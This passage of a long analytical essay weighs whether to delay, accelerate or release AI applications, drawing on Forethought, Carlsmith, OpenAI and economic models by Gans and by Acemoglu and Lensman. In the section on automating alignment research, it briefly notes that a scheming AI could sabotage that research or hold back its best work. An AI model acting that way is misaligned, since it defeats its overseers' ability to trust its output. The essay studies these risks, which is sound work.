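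United Nations University would have run scientific and consumer AI on parallel tracks. Science would have had priority for computing power, money and talent, while companies introduced consumer products in phases, starting with lower-risk uses. Schools, regulators and systems for detecting AI-made content would have had time to prepare. One reason for treating the two differently is that scientists already check results through experiments, peer review and replication, whereas nobody systematically checks the output of consumer products.

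The essay mentions cyberattacks and harmful substances, but most of its concerns are deepfakes, lost jobs and widening inequality. It doesn't estimate the size of these harms. It supports a slower consumer launch whether or not there is an acute risk period, and it adds little evidence about catastrophe. It also concedes that complete restriction wasn't feasible and would have prevented real benefits, such as accessibility tools for disabled people.

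*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) is about dangerous AI, not products that protect little. Grace counts three things as slowing it down: reducing the general speed of AI progress, moving effort away from work that leads more directly to risky outcomes, and halting categories of work until people can be confident that they are safe. A companion chatbot would be a target only if it contributed to one of those dangers. Her most relevant evidence is a list of technologies that people seem to have pursued far more slowly than they could have, because of concerns about safety or ethics. The list includes nuclear energy, gene drives, geoengineering and human cloning, so waiting for confidence that AI work is safe would not be a radical new policy.

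Slowing frontier AI development is a separate choice from delaying a product. Barnett and Scher's proposed halt would stop the training of more capable models, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that states should not race to build artificial general intelligence. A company could keep training at full speed without selling any videos, or stop training and still sell a chatbot based on an old model. If an enforced halt were already in place, the chatbot would do almost nothing to speed up frontier development, and the case for delaying it would depend on misuse and the resources it used.

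### Six applications

The table applies the argument to six applications. A coding agent is a system that writes and runs software with little supervision.

| Application | Protective value | Acceleration cost | Misuse | Cost of delay | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbot | Very low: addresses none of the main dangers | Low to medium: subscriptions can pay for larger models | Medium: a trusted companion can manipulate its user | Medium: some lonely people go without comfort | Delay if it speeds up the frontier |
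| Video generator | Very low | Uncertain: brings in revenue but also occupies chips | Medium to high: fraud, or faked footage during a crisis | Low: entertainment and cheaper film-making | Delay if it speeds up the frontier |
| Coding agent | Medium: can repair software and help with safety research | High: can do the same for frontier research | High: can help write attack code | High: many industries depend on software | Unclear |
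| Drug-discovery model | Low to medium: may help in a pandemic | Low if the model is narrow | Medium: could help someone search for toxic compounds | High: patients die | Release, with controls on dangerous uses |
| Flaw-finder | High if maintainers install the repairs | Low to medium | High: attackers can use the same flaws | High: known kinds of flaw stay open | Don't shelve it; choose who gets it first |
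| Negotiation assistant | Possibly high, but unproven | Very low | Medium: could help a small group gain power | Possibly high: missed agreements | Release, but hold back tools for binding threats |

These ratings are judgments based on what each product does, not measurements, and some are much more certain than others. The chatbot and the video generator fairly clearly protect little, since neither detects pathogens, repairs software or helps governments reach agreements. A flaw-finder fairly clearly protects more, so the argument for delaying products that protect little doesn't apply to it.

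The verdicts on the chatbot and the video generator are less secure because it is unclear even whether these products speed up or slow down frontier AI development. The generator speeds it up if revenue from videos pays for more chips, but slows it down if rendering videos takes chips that the company would otherwise use for training. In the second case, delaying the generator could make things worse. This also makes it harder to argue both that a product speeds up frontier development and that it takes computing power from protective work, because the more computing power a product takes from other work, the more likely it is to be holding back frontier training too.

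The recommendation on the coding agent is a guess, because the same agent could be used to repair hospital software or to speed up the training of a more dangerous model. A small change in the estimated mix of uses would reverse it.

The negotiation assistant is a better candidate for release, although nobody has shown that it would prevent a catastrophe. Forethought suggests that such tools could handle talks with many parties and little time, or process confidential information without revealing it to the other side. If the assistant turns out not to help, releasing it will have done little harm. Forethought also warns that coordination tools could help a small clique hold power at everyone else's expense, and that tools for making binding commitments could start a race to extort opponents with credible threats. These risks are reasons to leave some features out of the assistant, since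 a tool that searches for acceptable compromises doesn't need the power to carry out threats.

### Lives lost while medicine waits

About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, according to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Someone whose treatment arrives too late loses its benefit as permanently as they would in a catastrophe.

Grace gives an example of how caution can cause harm. The US drug regulator banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The ban can't be blamed for all of those deaths, because a vaccine might not have worked or reached most of those people. But if a vaccine would have saved even a small share of them, the delay caused many deaths.

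AI tools for drug discovery have a less direct effect on deaths. Hassabis told Abram on Huge Conversations that more than three million scientists use AlphaFold, but when she asked for a resulting drug that she could take, he could only point to candidates in clinical trials. Developing a drug takes about ten years on average, and only about 10 percent of candidates get through all the clinical stages. Bloomberg's *DeepMind CEO Sees AI Cutting Drug Discovery From Years to Months* (2025) reports that Hassabis hopes to make discovery much faster within a couple of years. Still, if a discovery tool comes out a year late, the drugs that depend on it may also reach patients a year late.

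In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) asks when society should continue rapid AI progress despite existential risk, and when it should stop. The answer depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses its value. Another source of entertainment adds little to an already comfortable life, while extra years let people enjoy everything they have for longer. In an article from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, Jones explains that halving mortality raises the existential risk people would accept from 4 percent to 25 percent or more. These figures apply to AI that transforms medicine as a whole, which no single drug-discovery model would do, but they support treating medicine differently from consumer products.

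Suppose a drug-discovery model would eventually prevent one death in a thousand, and holding it back for a year makes every resulting drug a year late. The delay then leads to about 62,000 deaths. An added risk of about 1 in 130,000 of a catastrophe that kills everyone leads to the same number of deaths in expectation. If a year of preparation lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, bringing dangerous AI forward by about seven hours adds that much risk. If the catastrophe is instead a pandemic that kills 1 percent of humanity, bringing dangerous AI forward by about four weeks leads to as many expected deaths as the drug delay.

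Seven hours is too small an effect to measure, and equally small effects could favour release. If the yearly hazard is 1 percent, the model could cancel the seven hours by cutting that hazard by less than a thousandth of its value for one year, perhaps through faster antiviral drugs. Such small and uncertain effects on both sides are a poor reason to accept 62,000 likely deaths. Supporters of delay should therefore normally exempt medical tools, unless a particular tool makes serious misuse easier or clearly advances frontier AI.

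### Revenue, foresight and indirect protection

Developers can reply that consumer products pay for safety research, but the same revenue can also pay for frontier training. If 10 percent goes to safety and 90 percent to frontier training, the spending lowers overall risk only if each safety dollar removes more than nine times as much risk as each frontier dollar adds. Safety research might be that productive, but a company that relies on this defence should show how it divides the money. The defence is much stronger for a company that has stopped frontier training or made a commitment that outsiders can check.

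Another difficulty is that people often fail to see what a technology will be good for. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but Grace points out that nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go in 2016, had no obvious protective or medical use, but Hassabis says it was the signal that his team was ready to work on scientific problems such as protein folding.

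AlphaGo is a reason to protect open-ended research, but not necessarily to sell products early, since DeepMind could learn from it without a consumer launch. ChatGPT is a harder case for supporters of delay, because only public use revealed how useful people would find chatbots. Hassabis says developers were so aware of their chatbots' flaws that they didn't realise this. A delay policy could reduce this problem with small trials and a fixed date for reviewing each decision. For example, a developer who thinks a companion chatbot would help people follow health advice during an epidemic could test it with one health service first.

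Protection can also be indirect. Forethought gives the example of AI that increases crop production. If hunger makes war more likely, and war makes an existential catastrophe more likely, better harvests could lower existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's point that richer societies pay more for safety is a broader argument of this kind. But if every such link counts in full, almost any useful product counts as protective, and the distinction between protective products and others is no longer useful.

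A tool's indirect benefit can be estimated by multiplying the effects along the causal chain. Suppose a crop tool reduces hunger by 5 percent, hunger accounts for a tenth of the risk of war, and war accounts for a tenth of a yearly hazard of 1 percent. If each effect is proportional, the tool cuts the hazard by 0.05 percent. A year of use then lowers total risk by about 0.0005 percentage points, and bringing dangerous AI forward by a little over four hours would cancel that benefit. The benefit could be enough to justify a crop tool with almost no effect on frontier AI, but not a product that brought dangerous AI a week closer. Indirect harms should be estimated the same way. A faked video that might worsen a crisis between nuclear powers should count against the video generator only in proportion to the chance that it would lead to war.

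## The case for bringing protective tools forward

Unlike a video generator, a pathogen monitor or a treaty-verification system might reduce dangers that already exist, so every month before people use one may leave them at greater risk. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argued for bringing such tools forward in a March 2025 Forethought paper on AI and existential security.

### What the tools would do

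Forethought chooses which AI applications to prioritize by asking what people must do to get through a danger. They must first see it coming and work out their options, then agree on a response, and then carry it out. Forethought's paper describes a cluster of applications for each of these three steps.

Tools for understanding include forecasting systems, fact-checkers and AI that helps people reason about moral questions. In a podcast interview about the paper, Vaintrob suggests a system that grades pundits' past statements and publishes their track records. A forecaster with a strong record could also help rivals reach an agreement, because both sides would expect the same consequences if they failed to agree.

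Her example of a coordination tool is an AI delegate that negotiates with other parties' delegates. Human negotiators can redraft a proposal only a few times, since each round takes research, informal talks and perhaps a vote. A delegate that knew its party's priorities, and what the party was willing to disclose, could test a huge number of drafts against the other delegates and bring back the best for a human to accept or reject. Similar systems could help check compliance without exposing secrets. A government might let an AI inspector trusted by its rival look inside a data centre. The inspector would report only whether the government is keeping the agreement, then erase everything else it learned.

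The tools aimed at particular risks include screening to stop people from synthesising dangerous viruses, stronger information security, and AI that does safety research. Vaintrob jokingly calls this a "cop-out cluster" because it includes whatever specialists already think is important. She leaves out medicine and tutoring, although she expects AI to do a lot of good in both, because she prioritises tools that prepare people for near-term existential dangers.

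### Why a few months could be enough

Forethought thinks deliberate effort may speed up the most obviously profitable or fashionable applications by only a few weeks or months. But when AI is improving quickly, a tool that lags three months behind the best models may be far weaker than it could be. Vaintrob imagines treaty-negotiation tools that would get their next big improvement in a month anyway. Getting it now could matter a great deal if the negotiators face a crisis this month.

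Speeding up a defence by a few months can also mean that it arrives before the threat it counters, which is the ordering effect calculated earlier. Forethought adds that arriving first may not be enough, because people need time to build other systems on top of the new capability. If a method for verifying treaties appeared a week before the weapons it was meant to monitor, governments would have no time to set up inspections.

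According to Forethought's appendices, even a short speed-up can be worth the effort if it comes at a crucial time, and a longer one can be worthwhile if early progress makes later progress faster. Better forecasting tools, for example, would produce data for training later versions.

Developing a protective tool early may help very little if the timing is wrong. If a forecasting tool is three months ahead of what the market would have produced, and a crisis comes a year after the market has caught up, the early work helps only through what it made possible later. Since nobody knows when a crisis will come, this favours work that stays useful across several generations of models, such as a good dataset.

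### Four ways to speed up a tool

Forethought proposes four ways to speed up a particular AI application. It leaves out new learning algorithms and most new model architectures, because these usually improve AI in general rather than one application. A forecasting assistant for government officials can illustrate all four.

Developers first need data and a way to score the results. They could give a model only the information available before a certain date, ask it for the probabilities of later events, compare these with what happened, and train it on the score. General models' training data already covers most well-known events, so Vaintrob suggests collecting time-stamped records of obscure ones, such as developments in a single small town. A good scoring method can itself speed up progress, because it gives developers a target and lets a system improve automatically, as AlphaGo did by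 playing against itself. Training for a high score may also improve abilities that nobody meant to speed up, so Forethought prefers measures with little spillover of this kind. It also suggests that a prize for better benchmarks may sometimes achieve more than collecting data directly.

The second lever is scaffolding, the software around a model that divides a task into steps and gives the model tools. For the forecasting assistant, one component might search the news, another look up how often similar events have happened, and a third combine several estimates. As Vaintrob remembers it, a 2023 paper from Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that scaffolding, better prompts and extra training for particular tasks could fairly easily improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in the computing power used for its initial training. The next model may make the scaffolding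 unnecessary, but officials would have had better forecasts in the meantime.

Computing power is the third. Today, a research director changes priorities by moving or hiring people. Once AI systems do much of the research, the director could instead give one project more chips. A developer could have thousands of AI systems work on forecasting or safety before using them to build its next frontier model. Few people control decisions like this, so Forethought wants to win over company leaders and governments in advance. Vaintrob thinks this is one of the things people will most regret starting late, because building support or changing how an institution works takes a long time. Support may not be enough, since OpenAI reportedly broke its promise to give its superalignment team computing power.

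The fourth lever is removing the other barriers that keep people from using a tool. Officials may be unable to use a good forecasting assistant because it doesn't meet their department's privacy rules, and making it secure could then help them more than making it more accurate. A funder could also promise to pay the makers of a fact-checker once enough people use it. Vaintrob returns to adoption repeatedly in the interview, and one failure she imagines is a finished AI adviser that nobody uses. One of her remedies is to improve the platforms people already rely on, for example by measuring how well informed people are after using an AI product.

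The best way to speed up a protective tool depends on what is delaying it and how soon people need it. A new dataset may take a long time to improve a tool, so it would be a poor choice for a threat expected within months.

Forethought concludes that perhaps 30 percent of people working on existential risk should focus on speeding up such applications now, and that the share could reasonably pass half once the applications are a big deal. Vaintrob calls 30 percent a loose number and guesses that it would mean at least five times as many people as now. The paper argues that this work is under-explored, that it can direct far more AI labour than human labour, and that many people can do it at once without competing for a few positions of influence. These reasons support moving more people into the area, but they don't show that 30 percent is better than 10. That would require comparing the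 next person's work on tools with what that person would otherwise do.

### Which change comes first

Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), which Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt wrote with Oliver Sourbut, applies the idea of ordering to society as a whole. It compares three ways AI could first change the world a great deal. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI so effectively that progress becomes extremely fast.

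| Path | What happens before the most advanced AI | What to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Silent intelligence explosion | AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off very rapid progress | Automated safety research; a coordinated slowdown |
| Turbocharged economy | AI agents speed up growth and research, while many people lose their jobs | Rules for AI agents; a healthy balance of power; governments that stay relevant |
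| Epistemics first | AI becomes part of how people find information, decide and coordinate | Ambitious plans for coordination; ways to tell which tools deserve trust |

On the silent path, institutions much like today's suddenly face superintelligence. On the epistemics-first path, leaders could understand their situation far better by the time superintelligence arrives, and large-scale agreements that are out of reach now might be feasible. In a post introducing the article, Vaintrob warns that if people plan only for today's world with AGI added, most of their preparation could be nearly worthless.

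Forethought thinks the order may be open to influence because it depends partly on human choices. Funders can pay for one technology before another, and institutions can adopt some tools faster than others. If the silent path is likely but not inevitable, speeding up coordination tools, which contribute little to building superintelligence, might move the world onto a safer path. Forethought also suggests that people today may have more influence over early changes than over later ones. They can predict early changes more accurately, and future people can deal with later ones, probably with a great deal of AI labour to help them. It doesn't conclude that people should always work on the earliest changes, because those may be small and some later ones need early preparation.

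The argument shows that some orders would be better than others, but gives less reason to think that anyone can choose between them. If the same general model can run a business, forecast a war and do AI research, these capabilities will appear at about the same time whatever funders do. Funders could still change when each application is ready and when people adopt it. Having good forecasting tools a year before an intelligence explosion would help officials, but it wouldn't stop a single developer from starting one. The paper expresses more confidence that the order matters than in its tentative answers about it. Getting the tools for understanding first is also an advantage only if they inform people rather than mislead them.

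### The price of safety when it peaks

Forethought lists automated safety research as one of many tools. A separate argument for speeding it up concerns the safety tax, which is the amount a developer must spend on safety relative to what it spends on making AI more capable.

In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt lets this tax vary with how powerful the technology is. Some problems have a lasting solution. Once builders have fire-resistant materials, they can use them in much larger buildings too. Computer security is an ongoing problem, because new infrastructure keeps giving attackers new ways in. Let C be the total investment in capability so far, and S(C) the total investment in safety required to keep technology at that level safe. The tax is then

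T(C) = S(C) / C

Cotton-Barratt expects the tax typically to rise to a peak and later settle at a lower level. For AI, he thinks the peak will probably come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. A developer that always spends 10 percent is safe while the required tax stays below 10 percent, but not if it reaches 40 percent at the peak.

Competition makes it hard for developers to afford a high peak in safety costs. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* summarises a model by Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu and a co-author in which rival developers divide their spending between safety, which lowers the chance of disaster, and performance, which determines how well they compete. A developer that puts 40 percent of its spending into safety may therefore lose to one that puts in 10 percent.

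Automating safety research can lower the tax, but the order matters. Suppose the next step in capability takes 1,000 researcher-years of capabilities work and 400 of safety work, and AI can make either kind of research four times as productive:

| Research that AI speeds up | Safety work | Capabilities work | Safety tax on this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 400 | 1,000 | 40% |
| Safety only | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
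| Both | 100 | 250 | 40% |
| Capabilities only | 400 | 250 | 160% |

If AI speeds up safety and capabilities research equally, the safety tax stays at 40 percent, and a developer that skips safety still gains the same proportional advantage. The tax falls only if safety research speeds up more. If capabilities research speeds up first, the tax is four times as high when the company is moving fastest.

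A developer may also be able to limit the safety tax to part of its work. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated?* proposes reserving expensive, very safe AI agents for the less than 1 percent of tasks that could lead to catastrophe. If a safe agent costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one and handles one action in 1,000, total costs rise by only about 10 percent. This works only if the developer can tell in advance which actions are dangerous, but it means safety research can be useful even when the resulting system is too expensive for everyday use.

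### AI for AI safety

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, uses the name "AI for AI safety" for the broad project of using AI labour to help civilisation handle the alignment problem. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he returns to two feedback loops from his earlier writing. In the first, AI systems help build more capable AI, which then does more of the building. In the second, they help make AI safer, which lets people safely give them more of the safety work. He is most frightened by scenarios where the first loop speeds up while safety still depends on human researchers, who are slow and few.

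Carlsmith's goal is an "alignment MVP", a term he adapts from Jan Leike's phrase "minimum viable product". It means AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Carlsmith argues that building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If humans could align a superintelligence alone, they could also build the MVP first and have its help with the rest. Even if they couldn't, they might still be able to build the MVP and then align a superintelligence with its help.

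The order of automation matters within safety research too. Carlsmith is most hopeful about automating empirical work, since people have a good record of checking ordinary science through experiments. Conceptual work is harder to check, because often the only way to test it is for other people to think about it. He would automate empirical research first and use it to improve methods for supervising AI that does conceptual research.

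AI may still automate capabilities research before alignment research. Much capabilities research has a clear score that goes up when the work succeeds, which makes it easier to train AI to do it. Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that poor evaluation also slows other kinds of automation, so companies have a strong reason to fix it. But they might fix it too late in an intelligence explosion to leave enough time for alignment.

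Forethought's levers could address some of the failures he lists. Alignment is a young field with few examples to train AI on, and someone has to do the tedious work of building software and interfaces for automated researchers. Companies may also give the project too little computing power. Better data and scaffolding wouldn't be enough if the AI were scheming (secretly pursuing power), because it could sabotage the research or hold back its best work. Safety researchers would first have to detect or prevent the scheming.

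Success could also come too late to help. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith stresses that the time available still matters even if AI systems do nearly all the alignment work. He therefore wants developers and governments to be able to slow down as well. For example, a company with a six-month lead could spend those months on automated safety research without falling behind its rivals.

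### When there is no time for tools

The main objection is that AI may go from modest to extremely capable before anyone can build and adopt protective tools. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes describes a scenario that was common in discussions of AI risk a decade or two ago. In it, a small team builds a system that improves itself from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power. Byrnes finds this far more plausible than most AI safety researchers do. If he is right, a health ministry that takes a year to buy software will be too late to benefit from tools that become possible only after this rapid improvement begins.

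Forethought has three replies. First, existing AI systems already seem close to the kinds that could bring about important changes. Second, large jumps in technology have been rare, so AI systems that fall short of AGI will probably be capable enough to change a lot. Third, adoption is often slow but can happen quickly once a product is good enough.

The first reply is the most convincing because it doesn't depend on how fast the later stages go. If today's models can already support a useful pathogen monitor, a hospital network can install it before any jump begins, and it will still detect pathogens afterwards. The reply fails for tools that need much more capable AI than exists today, which may include AI inspectors that two rival governments would both trust.

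The point about jumps is weaker, because progress can be smooth and still too fast for institutions. If AI became twice as capable every month, progress would have no jumps, but a ministry with a one-year buying process would receive a tool designed for systems thousands of times weaker than those in use by then. The argument therefore also depends on the third reply, that adoption can be quick. Quick adoption is much more plausible for an AI company using its own research tools than for governments negotiating a treaty.

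A second version of the objection is that people worried about AI should concentrate on the silent path even if it is unlikely, because their work would make the most difference there. Few others would be paying attention, the stakes would be extremely high, and the world would still look familiar enough to plan for. Forethought agrees that the lack of attention from others could give their work unusual influence, but thinks their work would also have extra influence in some of the other paths. It also doubts that people are in practice well placed to help if the explosion is silent.

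Uncertainty about how fast AI will advance reduces a tool's value but doesn't eliminate it. If there is a 40 percent chance that AI will advance too fast for anyone to adopt a tool, the tool's expected benefit falls by 40 percent. For the tool in the first row of the earlier break-even table, the acceleration that would cancel the benefit falls from about five weeks to about three, if nothing else changes. Someone who is almost certain of a silent explosion should give up on most tools that need wide adoption. They would still have reason to speed up automated safety research, because a developer can use it internally as soon as it works.

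## The case for early release to everyone

Bringing a protective tool forward requires deciding in advance which danger it should address. Supporters of early release doubt that developers or governments can identify that danger before people use a system. They want the public to get new AI systems while the systems are still fairly weak, so that problems appear when they do little damage and institutions can adjust before the next system arrives.

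### Iterative deployment

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, calls this strategy iterative deployment. Its 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one. Releasing increasingly powerful systems gives people time to experience the benefits and harms, and governments time to write rules, while the stakes are relatively low. The company wanted to avoid a situation where humanity has only one chance to get things right.

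The strategy depends on the view that AI develops continuously. According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company once thought AGI would arrive in a single sudden moment, and that the safe way to prepare was to treat existing systems with more caution than their abilities seemed to require. It cites its 2019 decision to initially withhold GPT-2, a language model, for fear of misuse as an example of this approach. It now expects a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, so it thinks developers can learn from the current one how to make the next one safe.

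Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, disputes this history. In The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, he argues that OpenAI was already practicing iterative deployment when it released GPT-2 gradually, starting with a smaller version. "Iterative deployment" can therefore mean either a cautious release in stages or a quick release to everyone, and evidence for releasing in stages doesn't always support releasing quickly to everyone.

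The best evidence for early release is that developers often fail to predict what will go wrong. OpenAI's *Language model safety and misuse* reports that, over two years of outside developers using GPT-3 and other models, misuse often took different forms from those the company had feared most. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives a medical example. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Doctors prescribe these once they suspect sepsis, so the input improved the test results but didn't help the tool warn doctors earlier. A trial in a few hospitals would probably have exposed the same mistake, so the example supports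 testing in real use more than releasing a tool everywhere at once.

OpenAI still defends the strategy in 2026, with conditions. In *Our principles*, its chief executive, Altman (2026), writes that society needs to contend with each new level of capability, which takes time and can't be done in isolation. He adds that iterative deployment is not the company's only safety strategy, and that developers and governments may sometimes have to solve serious problems before going further. In the 2023 statement, OpenAI had already promised to change its plans significantly if the harms of release, such as helping malicious actors or speeding up an unsafe race, came to outweigh the benefits, but it didn't explain how anyone would recognise that point.

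### The stored-up shock

If a developer keeps its systems private while improving them, the public may eventually meet several years of progress at once. Suppose AI advances by one step a year, and a release's disruption equals the square of the number of steps it contains. Four yearly releases then cause four units of disruption in total, while one release after four years causes sixteen. If disruption is instead proportional to the number of steps, both schedules cause four units, so holding systems back adds no disruption.

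For early release to soften a future shock, people must also adapt between releases. If schools and banks need three years to adjust to each release, they will still fall behind when releases come yearly. OpenAI warned in 2026 that the gap between what AI can do and how people use it is widening, leaving society largely unprepared, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Issues Warning on AI's Acceleration From Inside the Fast Lane*. This supports the worry about a future shock but casts doubt on early release as the remedy, because the gap widened while companies were constantly releasing new models to the public.

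If a company withholds a product but continues training, the eventual jump in capability will be larger. An enforced halt to training, like the one Barnett and Scher propose, would stop the jump from growing and give institutions time to catch up.

People can also prepare for some capabilities without having the product. A demonstration is enough to convince a government that a model can find flaws in hospital software, but a government can't learn from one how a million teenagers will behave after a year with a companion chatbot.

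### Slow adoption and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, even if the underlying methods improve quickly. Companies first have to turn the methods into applications, and people then have to change how they work. Electric dynamos had little effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factories had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers before they could benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes would do the most harm, which would give regulators time to respond. After the "Flash Crash" of 2010, in which automated trading seems to have played a part, regulators introduced circuit breakers that halt trading.

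For catastrophic risks, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage from events that nobody can predict. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* uses the term similarly and compares resilience to the seatbelts and other systems that societies built around the car. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast resilience with nonproliferation, their name for policies that restrict who can have powerful AI. They argue that nonproliferation is brittle because one leaked model can defeat it. They also argue that it leaves many applications dependent on a few models with the same weaknesses, so one attack could affect many of them, much as worms in the 2000s could spread through the many computers that ran Windows.

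Their support for wide release has limits. They think some measures, such as early warning systems and legal protection for whistleblowers, would help whatever AI turns out to be. Open release of models would help if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing measures like open release cautiously and being ready to change course.

Slow adoption both supports and weakens the case for early release. If a tool takes 20 years to spread, a six-month difference in its release date has little effect on what society learns from early use or loses by waiting. Early release is most useful when people adopt a tool fast enough to reveal its problems but slowly enough that the problems can be fixed. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that very rapid adoption could leave regulators unable to act in time, though they had seen no adoption that fast in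 high-stakes work.

Wide use doesn't guarantee learning either. Social media has had billions of users, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that researchers still disagree about its harms because social problems are hard to trace to a particular product.

### Gans: adopting in order to learn

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) examines how regulators find out whether a technology is harmful. In each of the model's two periods, a planner chooses what share of society adopts AI, from nobody to everybody. Full adoption brings a benefit b. With probability μ, AI is harmful, and full adoption also causes damage d, which is larger than b. Both the benefit and the damage are proportional to the share of society that adopts AI.

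Gans assumes that only real use can reveal the harm. If AI is harmful, full adoption in the first period always reveals it, and adoption by a tenth of society reveals it with a 10 percent chance. Suppose the planner can also reverse adoption, and values the second period at a fraction β of the first. Full adoption is then worthwhile if

b − μd + β(1 − μ)b > 0

The first two terms are the expected result of the first period. The last term is the value of continuing if no harm appears. If harm does appear, the planner stops, and the second period brings neither benefit nor damage.

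Let b be 1, d be 4 and β be 0.9. Without any learning, the planner should adopt AI only if the chance of harm is below 25 percent. Now suppose that chance is 35 percent. The first period has an expected loss of 0.4, but the option of continuing is worth 0.585, so adoption has an expected gain of 0.185. The trial is worth its expected loss in the first period because it reveals whether to keep the technology. The limit in this example is about 39 percent. (The general formula is (1 + β)b / (d + βb). Gans's January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, which doesn't follow from its own payoff.)

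The conclusion changes if researchers can discover the harm without anyone adopting the technology, which Gans calls lab learning. The table shows the best level of adoption in the first period under his model, using the same numbers and assuming that a laboratory would find a real harm half the time.

| Chance that AI is harmful | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible | Lab learning, reversible | Lab learning, irreversible |
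|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 69% | 100% | none |
| 28% | 100% | 42% | none | none |
| 35% | 100% | none | none | none |
| 45% | none | none | none | none |

At a 20 percent chance of harm, a planner who can't reverse adoption should wait for the laboratory if there is one, and otherwise run a large but incomplete trial. At 28 percent, the only reason to adopt AI in the first period is to learn from it.

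Gans thinks lab learning works well for products that behave the same way inside and outside the lab, as many drugs and building materials do. It works less well when the outcome depends on how people respond. Generative AI in schools might discourage students at first and later give them better ways to learn, and no short trial would show both effects.

Gans also wants governments to prepare for harms, for example by investing in cybersecurity. In his model, when adoption is reversible and people can discover harms only by using the technology, this preparation weakens the case for accelerating adoption, because a planner who can limit the damage has less need to discover harms early. In a commentary for a general audience, he recommends making adoption easier to reverse.

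### Acemoglu and Lensman: waiting because mistakes may be permanent

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, recommend the opposite, that society adopt a technology like AI gradually. In their model, many sectors of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, and if it does, some sectors that have switched can't go back. Society learns about this risk only as time passes. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, and wider use doesn't speed up the learning.

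A sector should switch when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck:

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N / (ρ − g_N)]

Q_O and Q_N are the productivity of the old and new technologies, g_O and g_N are their growth rates, and α measures how well the new technology suits the sector. μ is the chance that a disaster is coming, and λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is coming. η is the chance that the sector can't switch back, δ times Q_N is the damage each year after a disaster, and ρ is the discount rate. The terms in brackets are the value of the old technology's lost output plus the lasting net damage from the new one.

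Suppose a sector produces 100 units a year with the old technology and 110 with the new one, and a disaster would cause damage equal to three times the new output. Acemoglu and Lensman use a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming, an average wait of 20 years for it, and a 50 percent chance that the sector is then stuck with the new technology. They use a discount rate of 4 percent, with growth of 2 percent under the old technology and 2.6 percent under the new. Switching now gains 10 units this year. If the sector were stuck after a disaster, it would lose about 20,700 units over all later years. The chance of this happening in the first year is 0.5 percent, which makes the expected loss about 104 units, so the sector should wait. If the chance of being stuck was below about 5 percent, the sector should switch immediately.

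With damages ranging from one to five times output across sectors, the best plan takes about 40 years to reach full adoption. Surprisingly, it takes almost 60 if the new technology grows faster, at 3.8 percent. Solving the condition sector by sector shows that faster growth brings the least harmful sector's switch forward from about year 18 to year 9, but delays the most harmful sector's switch from about year 43 to year 59, because the damage from a disaster grows along with the technology.

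Most of this delay comes from slow learning. If a disaster would become apparent after two years on average instead of twenty, the most harmful sector could switch after about 12 years instead of 43 in the slower-growth case. Early use might speed up learning. Acemoglu and Lensman leave this possibility out of their model, but say it could justify experiments in a few sectors. They add that early adoption might instead increase the risk.

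Private firms switch too soon in the model because they don't pay for all the damage they cause. In one example, where firms count only the square root of the full damage, the most harmful sector would switch in about year 30 instead of year 43. The paper proposes a "regulatory sandbox" that lets low-damage sectors choose freely and bars high-damage sectors from using the technology until a set date. Narayanan and Kapoor object to labelling whole fields as high-risk, because an insurer might use AI to reject claims or only to read scanned forms. Limits by sector also work better for applications than for general models. A regulator can stop banks from letting AI approve payments, but that doesn't stop criminals from using a public model to write fraudulent emails.

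Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) take a middle course in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. A regulator first decides whether to allow immediate release or require a trial, then uses the trial's results to approve the system or withdraw it. This keeps much of the learning that Gans wants while exposing fewer people to the harm.

### Which accidents give a useful warning

Gans's case for early adoption relies on a model in which a small trial causes little damage and the harm it reveals is the same harm that wider use would cause. He applies the argument mainly to dangers with recent precedents, such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, and notes that fears of catastrophe are mostly about AGI.

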